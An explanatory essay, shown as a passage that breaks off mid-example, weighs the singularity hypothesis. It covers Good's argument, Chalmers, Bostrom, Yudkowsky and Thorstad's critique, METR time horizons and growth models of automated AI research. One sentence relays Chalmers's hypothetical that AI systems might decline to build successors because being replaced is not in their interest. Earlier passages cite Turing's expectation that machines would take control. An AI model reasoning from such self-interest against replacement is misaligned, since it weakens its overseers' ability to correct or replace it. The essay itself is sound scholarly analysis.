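# The Singularity Hypothesis: Whether, When and Where an Intelligence Explosion Could Happen

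## What does the singularity hypothesis claim?

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve AI could cause a rapid jump in machine intelligence, to far beyond human abilities. Its supporters usually call the jump an intelligence explosion. The idea is about as old as computing, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers, futurists and novelists, because no machine could do much of the work of building machines. But AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and those companies aim to automate the rest of the research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

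### Good's argument

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed an early version of the hypothesis. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, which he described as early as his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Once people have a machine that is good enough, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows.

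The version everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
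5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are coherent, but there is a gap in the reasoning at the fourth. Good describes a machine designing a better machine, whereas an explosion needs a long chain of such designs, in which each system builds the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that Good left this repetition implicit. For the chain to explode, two further conditions must hold, both unstated in the argument.

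One assumption is that each machine in the chain is better at designing machines than its maker. A machine could be better than its maker at mathematics and conversation but no better at designing machines, in which case the machine it designed would not be much of an improvement.

The other is that each improvement is not so much harder than the last that the difficulty cancels out the machines' extra ability. Suppose intelligence had a score, and the first machine-designed machine gained 10 points on its predecessor. If every later generation gained half as much as the one before, the gains would be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total would never exceed 20. The machines could then keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence but reject its certainty, because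 an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process hits a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole however plentiful everything else becomes.

In another respect, Good's 1965 definition is stricter than the argument needs. It requires a machine that beats people at everything, while his 1959 lecture required only one "good enough" to design a better one. Present-day discussion has returned to the weaker condition, which an AI could meet by being superb at AI research, even if it wrote novels badly.

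Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of the systems that companies build today. Good did not try to predict how the later machines would work, since machines would design them all.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" did not come from Good. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, linked the term to minds greater than human. Vinge thought von Neumann had been referring to ordinary technical progress.

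For Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, the singularity is a limit on prediction, the point "where our models must be discarded". He argues by analogy with the gap between animals and people. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can test possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would outpace us in a similar way. Vinge quoted Good's argument and expected the runaway it describes, but he listed several routes to superhuman intelligence besides machines that design machines, including large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

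The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the term in yet another sense, to describe a curve of exponential growth. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technological change has always been exponential, because each method that reaches its limits is replaced by another, as vacuum tubes were by transistors. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This too would end in a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but it would look like a rupture only to people whose brains had not been enhanced. The curve has no mathematical break, and its growth rates remain finite.

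Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, sorted these ideas into schools in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Their mild forms support one another, but their strong forms conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 assumes that forecasting still works after machines have overtaken people, which contradicts the strong version of Vinge's view, and that progress still moves at the pace of human engineers, which contradicts Good's. Yudkowsky compares Good's explosion to a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Current debates about automating AI research concern Good's idea, which is the subject from here on.

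"Singularity" also has an exact mathematical meaning, which is a point in a growth model at which some quantity would reach infinity in finite time. If an AI's capability doubled in a year, doubled again in six months, then again in three, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects this to happen in the world. As in physics, the infinity indicates that some factor the model leaves out must become dominant before that date.

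This matters because recent papers use "intelligence explosion" for different events. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. By the first definition, an explosion will presumably never occur, even if AI someday makes a century's progress in a year. The second describes something that could happen, and it is the sense used below.

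### A ladder of claims

A good deal of the quarrel over the singularity comes from people defending or attacking different claims under one name. Five of them form a ladder, and each can hold while the next fails:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI does all of it.
3. AI progress keeps speeding up without more human labour or more computer chips.
4. The speed-up lasts long enough to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work.
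5. All this happens soon.

AI already helps improve AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples ranging from AI that found better procedures for training other AI (2016) to AI that found a faster way of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in the field (2022). Recursive self-improvement occurs whenever AI contributes to better AI, which then contributes more. The term includes loops in which humans still do nearly everything and loops that give a small boost and then fizzle out. Loops of this kind are common in technology and have not caused an explosion so far. For example, Chan and colleagues note that better chips run better chip-design software.

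Full automation of AI research is a much stronger condition. It requires AI to do every research task at least as well and as cheaply as human researchers. AI that wrote every line of code would still not meet this condition if people had to decide which experiments were worth running. Cunningham and colleagues mention such a "lack of taste" as one reason humans might still be needed. They also distinguish what AI can do from what companies let it do, since slow adoption or regulation might keep people in jobs that AI could fill.

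Good thought automation was enough for an intelligence explosion. But an automated workforce might raise the pace of progress tenfold and hold it there, or raise it and then slow down as the easy discoveries ran out. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress keeps speeding up while human labour and hardware stay fixed. A tenfold jump that then levelled off would still count as an intelligence explosion, because it would fit five years of progress into six months. Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin before automation was complete, if AI did enough of the work to make the feedback loop strong.

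In a software intelligence explosion, all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This type gets most of the attention because improved software can be put back into use almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, describes two others, one that also requires AI to improve chip technology and one that requires it to improve both chip technology and chip production. If software improvements alone were too weak to cause an explosion, adding these slower feedback loops might be enough.

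Acceleration may not lead to superintelligence. The strength of the feedback loop can change as it runs, and Cunningham and colleagues think bottlenecks would probably weaken it, turning the explosion into a growth spurt. They also suggest that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills of AI research but much more slowly at most other valuable work. In addition, several of the models track how efficiently AI runs but not how intelligent it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that labour is what explodes in such a model. The number of researchers keeps growing, but each is about as able as before. Enough of them might well find a way to superintelligence, but the model doesn't include that step.

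The date of a singularity is a separate question from its mechanism. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected it in the first half of the twenty-first century. No such machine was built by Good's date, which counts against his forecast but not against the mechanism.

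### How developers make and run an AI model

These claims are easier to judge if we know what the loop would have to improve. A present-day AI model is a very long list of numbers inside a computer program, and training adjusts those numbers until the program's output is useful. Developers first have the program predict the next piece of a passage from the internet, adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. They then train it on demonstrations by human experts of how to do a task well. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on a further method, called reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check sorts the successes from the failures, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. This method works best where a computer can check the results quickly and cheaply.

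A long training run can take three months or more. It produces a file from which the developer can run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow. For research work, each copy usually runs as an agent, which means it repeatedly takes an action using tools such as a code editor and receives the result before taking the next. Because the model can be copied, full automation is very different from hiring. Leading developers now employ thousands of people, but Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at about today's running costs, the hardware of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

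Compute is the field's word for computing hardware and its use. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run it. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, for instance by training small models to see whether a new method helps. An automated laboratory would need all three, to run the AI systems that do the research, test their proposals and train the successor. A chip used for one of these jobs is not available for the others at the same time.

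Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700, or roughly two and a half times a year. For that task, one 2026 chip running 2026 methods does the work of 700 identical chips running 2019 methods. We can infer little from this measure about the abilities people care about, and the gain may differ for larger models. But it shows how better software can substitute for more hardware, and a software intelligence explosion would depend on gains of this kind.

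### Two measures of capability

The best-known measure of what AI can do is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

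*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 (March 2023) reached 4 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because it could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. In November 2026, METR's researchers published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

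A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. An AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes, but it cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in the earlier set as self-contained, precisely specified and automatically scorable, and the human times as those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Ordinary jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, argues that the length of task AI can handle inside the companies is far shorter than the charts suggest and is growing more slowly. The update also showed a weakness in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests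 of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This failure matters for the prospect of full automation because designing good tests is part of AI research.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines the scores of 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. Any one test is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. Epoch AI therefore borrows a method that educational testing uses to compare pupils who sat different exams. When several models have taken some of the same tests, the method estimates both how hard each test is and how capable each model is. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 (at its medium setting), so a model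 with 150 points isn't necessarily 15% more capable than one with 130.

The choice of scale affects what counts as acceleration. A time horizon that doubles every four months goes from one hour to eight in a year, and from eight to 64 in the next. That looks like runaway growth when plotted in hours, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency as a growth rate that rises as the technology improves, with human labour and hardware held fixed. By that standard, steady doubling is not acceleration, because the doublings have to come closer together.

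## Why expect an explosion, and why do critics doubt the reasoning?

Good gave no support for the two assumptions his argument depends on, that each machine is a better designer than its maker and that improvements do not get too hard too fast. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later tried to support them, as did Yudkowsky. A newer argument is based on how many AI researchers one company could run, rather than on how clever they are.

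### Chalmers on intelligence and design

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorts machines into three grades. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
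3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to continue could stop them.

For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should do it faster. This second argument is flawed because intelligence may have arisen on Earth by extraordinary luck, and on the planets where it failed to arise there is nobody to notice. Whether premise 2 holds depends on how people make the first AI. Having children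 produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Developers can, however, improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

The argument for an explosion depends on premise 3. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its maker, and that 10% more intelligence always brings at least 10% more ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The AI+ can then make a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same in turn. After 49 generations of 10% gains, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level. If each gain were instead half the previous one, intelligence would level off about a fifth above where it started.

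The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes. At one a year, those 49 steps would take about half a century, and superintelligence would arrive too slowly to call it an explosion. Chalmers gets the speed by separately assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than brains. If the machines also design faster chips and then run on them, the generations keep getting shorter. He treats this "speed explosion" as independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent.

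Chalmers supports proportionality with the example of Turing, suggesting that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it tells us little about much later rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also thinks the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

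Chalmers partly answered this in the original paper. The argument can replace "intelligence" with any ability that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming. If better programmers can write programs that program better still, that skill will explode. Whether other abilities, such as doing science or making peace, explode with it depends on how closely they are tied to programming. This deals with the slide between intelligence and design, but not with the complaint about the single case. Proportionality need only hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which helps a little, but nobody has shown that it holds for that many.

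Chalmers more or less accepts this. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries, he writes that the argument's success may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regrets that no commentator examined it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the brain's capacity limits how much a pupil can absorb. AI design may well differ from teaching on both points, but the form of Good's argument cannot establish that it does.

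Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation rather than diminishing returns. People may choose not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may decline to build successors because they see that being replaced is not in their interest.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Thorstad sets out the argument that follows from this. Once an AI can do design work, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays low in the meantime, the result is an explosion.

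How fast this goes depends on the bottom of the fraction. Let effort be proportional to intelligence:

- If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel, and the system gains the same amount every year.
- If resistance stays constant, the system grows in proportion to its size, which gives steady doubling.
- If resistance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is proportional to intelligence squared. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date.

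Bostrom's worked example belongs to the last case. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom cites Moore's law and advances in software as reasons to think resistance would fall. If the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, then each doubling must have made the next unit of progress half as hard. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, because the research needed to keep chips improving rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity also isn't the same as intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to conclude that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad is right that the history of chips doesn't support falling resistance, and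 therefore doesn't support the curve that reaches infinity.

Bostrom has other reasons to expect low resistance. Engineers could trim and copy a simulated brain, give an AI far more knowledge, such as the contents of the Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts these as likely improvements but denies that they add up to an explosion. He points out that humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. Events since 2014 fit his reading fairly well, since training on vast amounts of text made AI much more capable but no explosion followed.

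Thorstad dismisses the two remaining suggestions as restatements of the hope. The first is that a single insight into software could produce superintelligence, and the second is that an AI could pass a threshold beyond which it improves mainly through its own reasoning. There is still no evidence for the first. The second looks less empty than it did, since Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now carry out major parts of AI research, some of them autonomously. But AI systems can do a large share of the research without making it accelerate, and Bostrom's argument requires acceleration.

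### Yudkowsky and the evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks for evidence in the fossil record instead. He first quantifies his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction using k, which in a pile of uranium is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If the equivalent number for AI is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. If k is slightly above 1, he expects what he calls "combustion", a gradual acceleration like that of the world economy, and he roughly attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1, the result is an explosion, provided the gains feed back into the process quickly.

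The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows why the last condition matters. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, with the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky's case for a high k goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection improved the brains of our ancestors by a blind process that worked in much the same way throughout.
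2. The record shows no sign that each further gain in intelligence took much longer than the one before.
3. So better minds did not become steeply harder to build on the way to human level, and there is no known reason for the difficulty to shoot up just beyond it.
4. Selection pushed from outside at a more or less steady rate, whereas an AI working on itself would push harder as it improved.
5. So an AI's progress should accelerate.

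The evidence for step 2 is that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, or need a hundredfold increase in brain hardware. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same gross anatomy. This counts against the common sceptical claim that steady gains in intelligence require exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could do more than human history since then suggests, because people invented farming, science and computers but could never use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

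An obvious objection is that selection on brains would have intensified as our ancestors came to compete more through intelligence than physical strength. Successive gains might then have taken equal amounts of time but rapidly increasing amounts of selection, as we would expect if returns were diminishing.

Yudkowsky replies, using population genetics, that if each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the last, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and if it succeeds, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations, while one that raises it by 0.1% has a 0.2% chance and takes about 18,000. Yudkowsky allows that small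 gains in intelligence may have brought disproportionately large reproductive benefits, for instance if everyone wanted the slightly cleverer mate, whereas an AI working on a technical problem would get no such benefit.

The argument is some evidence against the idea that intelligence always gets exponentially harder to increase. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it relies on one evolutionary lineage and uses brain size and a few tools as stand-ins for intelligence, and because what was easy for evolution may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky himself raises the possibility that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees came from a single change, the ability to pass on accumulated knowledge. Current AI models already learn from that knowledge, so they may not get a second jump of the same kind.

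He also predicts that a self-improving AI will either get stuck without outside help or improve explosively fast, with perhaps only a narrow zone in between. So far, AI has contributed more and more to its own improvement, while progress has remained what Chan and colleagues call "rapid but largely steady". This does not refute the prediction, because people are still supplying outside help, but it shows that a long middle stage is possible with that help.

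### Millions of copies

None of this is needed for the argument from numbers, which starts from AI that is merely as good as an expert researcher:

1. A company develops AI that can do an expert's research at about the running cost of present systems.
2. It can run as many copies as its chips allow.
3. So its research workforce becomes enormously larger almost at once.
4. The larger workforce finds more efficient software, which lets the same chips run still more researchers.

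Chan and colleagues arrive at their figure of millions of researchers by counting tokens, the short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, in which language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. To find out how many tokens make up a day's research, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Then:

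10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million. The figure for a day's research could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computation to run than today's systems, which may be false. The half-million figure comes from models that were not yet expert researchers, and better ones may need to think for longer or use more computation per token. But the argument can hold even if this assumption is badly wrong. If a day of expert work took a hundred times as much computation, the same chips would still support 200,000 researchers. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its inference compute for research and none for customers, so a real company would have fewer AI researchers.

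The workforce would then grow. Depending on the task, the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because hardware has become cheaper. Even if software alone cut the price only 9-fold a year, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in about two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Yudkowsky lists further advantages over human workers, who spend many years in school, work only part of the day, and have to pass on what they know by talking. A copied AI starts out with everything the original has learned.

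Adding researchers may not increase research output proportionally, though. Twenty million researchers might have many of the same ideas, and they would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues concede that some of the most valuable work is hard to divide up, and that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They respond that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This is a fair reason to think researchers matter at present numbers, but it does not show that the ten-millionth copy would add anything.

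Speed helps more than numbers when each step depends on the one before, because a faster thinker finishes the whole sequence sooner. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us even if a human genius could have had every one of its thoughts. So speed and numbers might produce something close to superintelligence even if minds cannot get much cleverer than ours, although a faster thinker would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

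### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the growth that is supposed to follow. The hypothesis he disputes is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of the average human and humanity's fate rests largely with the machines. He thinks such a claim starts out improbable, so a few suggestive considerations cannot make it credible.

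Fast growth usually stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. But Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI to level off too is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. A new fisherman would face the same difficulty. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that AI researchers would be exempt from diminishing returns. But the feedback loop also adds researchers, and progress can speed up if their number grows faster than ideas get harder to find. In the case of chips, the required research effort rose eighteenfold while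 chips improved by a factor of many thousands. A research workforce that had grown as fast as chips improved would have easily more than made up for the added difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, so their existence cannot settle the matter, which depends on how steep they are.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power stations all take time to build, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that every one of these steps could become thousands of times faster. Physics also limits how much chips can improve. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times the width of an atom, and circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them.

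Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to increase it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, resources would have to grow faster than exponentially for it to grow exponentially.

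The strength of this objection depends on the units used. Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, and each extra 400 points between two players multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in points but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of units also matters to Chalmers's argument for an explosion. He noted in 2010 that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

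Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential gains. METR's time horizon, which has doubled every few months, now looks like one. But developers have also been multiplying the compute behind their models, so the time horizon does not show that intelligence keeps pace with resources. For a software intelligence explosion, a more useful measure is the number of AI researchers that a given amount of compute can run. If better software halves the compute each researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, even if none of them is more intelligent.

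### Chollet on environment and science

In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so it cannot be turned up on its own inside a brain. He also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system of great intelligence, and it has not exploded. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts Chollet among the critics who think that limits on self-improvement, or diminishing returns, rule out a rapid rise beyond human control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down what people say about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records a similar argument that self-improving AI would meet the same kind of friction as science, which consumes exponentially more resources to produce linear output.

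Chollet's point about environment has considerable merit. A brilliant child who grew up without books, tools or colleagues would not invent the transistor. Several commentators on Chalmers's paper raised similar worries about bodies and culture, and Chalmers answered that designers could provide both by putting the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems. Language models have acquired much of human culture more easily, from text, but they cannot get from text the result of an experiment that nobody has done. In AI research, an agent can often run the experiment on a computer and immediately see whether a change helped, while in biology, as Chan and colleagues note, feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Chollet's point is therefore a stronger argument against an AI quickly mastering everything than against one quickly getting better at AI research.

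The comparison with science is harder to assess. Scientific instruments have improved enormously, but the scientists using them have hardly improved, and automation would replace those scientists. Most of the extra researchers in science have also come from a growing and better-educated population, whereas an automated laboratory could use its own discoveries to create more researchers.

Even so, the comparison would defeat the argument for an explosion if its "linear output" were what feeds back into the loop. Suppose that every tenfold increase in research effort adds 1,000 AI researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 would then produce only 1,000 more, far too few for the next tenfold increase, and the loop would stop. Now suppose that every tenfold increase instead doubles efficiency four times. This output is also linear if we count doublings, but four doublings make the workforce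 sixteen times larger, which is more than enough for the next tenfold increase. The loop would then continue, even though both cases have exponential input and linear output.

### The extreme version and the moderate one

Much of this criticism addresses a very strong version of the hypothesis. In *Bostrom's* example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 18 months on its way to infinity, and Thorstad's definition requires growth to continue through several orders of magnitude. Here, "intelligence explosion" has a more modest meaning, years of progress in months or less. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical reply to the recent critics, makes a similar distinction. It judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

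Some objections, such as physical limits, apply only to the extreme version of the hypothesis. Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence and unlimited speed, but not ten years of ordinary progress in one year, unless AI is already close to what physics allows. Chalmers finds it unlikely that even human brains are close to that limit. A tenfold speed-up that lasts a year or two also requires less evidence, since it is a much less extraordinary claim than a thousandfold rise in intelligence. And according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time.

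Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks is compatible with the moderate version. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole goes ten times as fast, which is already an explosion in this sense. But if only half of the work can be sped up, the whole can never go more than twice as fast, which is a gain in productivity but not an explosion. A sceptic can therefore reject even the moderate version by showing that a large part of AI research will be hard to automate or speed up.

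Diminishing returns could undermine both versions. If they are steep enough, an automated workforce of millions would use up the easy discoveries and then slow down, perhaps before it had made even a few years' worth of progress in one year. If they are gentler, each round of improvement would add researchers faster than the remaining problems get harder. We cannot tell from the fishing pond or the fossil record which case applies to AI software.

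## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

In a simple model, there is an exact threshold for how steep diminishing returns must be to stop an explosion. The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how technology advances, and much recent work on self-improving AI starts from it.

### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research labour that goes into improving it. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software improves at this speed:

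dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the amount that A gains per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A gives growth as a proportion of the present level, which is easier to read:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda), at the top of the fraction, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast.

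The bottom of the fraction, β (beta), measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β is 0, they don't get harder at all, and if β is 1, the growth rate a given team can achieve halves every time A doubles.

With a fixed staff of people, growth therefore fades for any β above 0, because A keeps rising while E stays put. A laboratory that wants steady growth has to keep hiring, as the chip industry did. Suppose it doubles its workforce. The top of the fraction rises by a factor of 2^λ, and growth returns to its old rate once the bottom has risen by the same factor, which happens when A has doubled λ/β times. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort: the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. (Economists usually count all the effort accumulated so far, which gives the same answer if the workforce grows steadily.)

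With full automation, AI does all the research, so if A measures how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, E rises in proportion to A. If r = 1.4, doubling the workforce makes software about 2.6 times better before progress drops back to its old pace. The same chips can then run 2.6 times as many researchers. This is a larger increase than the doubling that began the round, so progress speeds up in the next round. If r = 0.7, doubling the workforce makes software only 1.6 times better, so each increase is smaller than the last and the loop fades.

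In symbols, replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth gets faster as A rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down. At exactly 1 it stays constant, a case that Cunningham and colleagues call a knife-edge because the slightest change in either exponent ends it.

### Nine doublings

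Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of historical estimates for three areas of AI research. A λ above 1, which is unusual, means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave a reason to expect this of machines. Human scientists share their ideas mostly through speech, which carries very little information, whereas each part of a large machine could quickly access everything the others contain.

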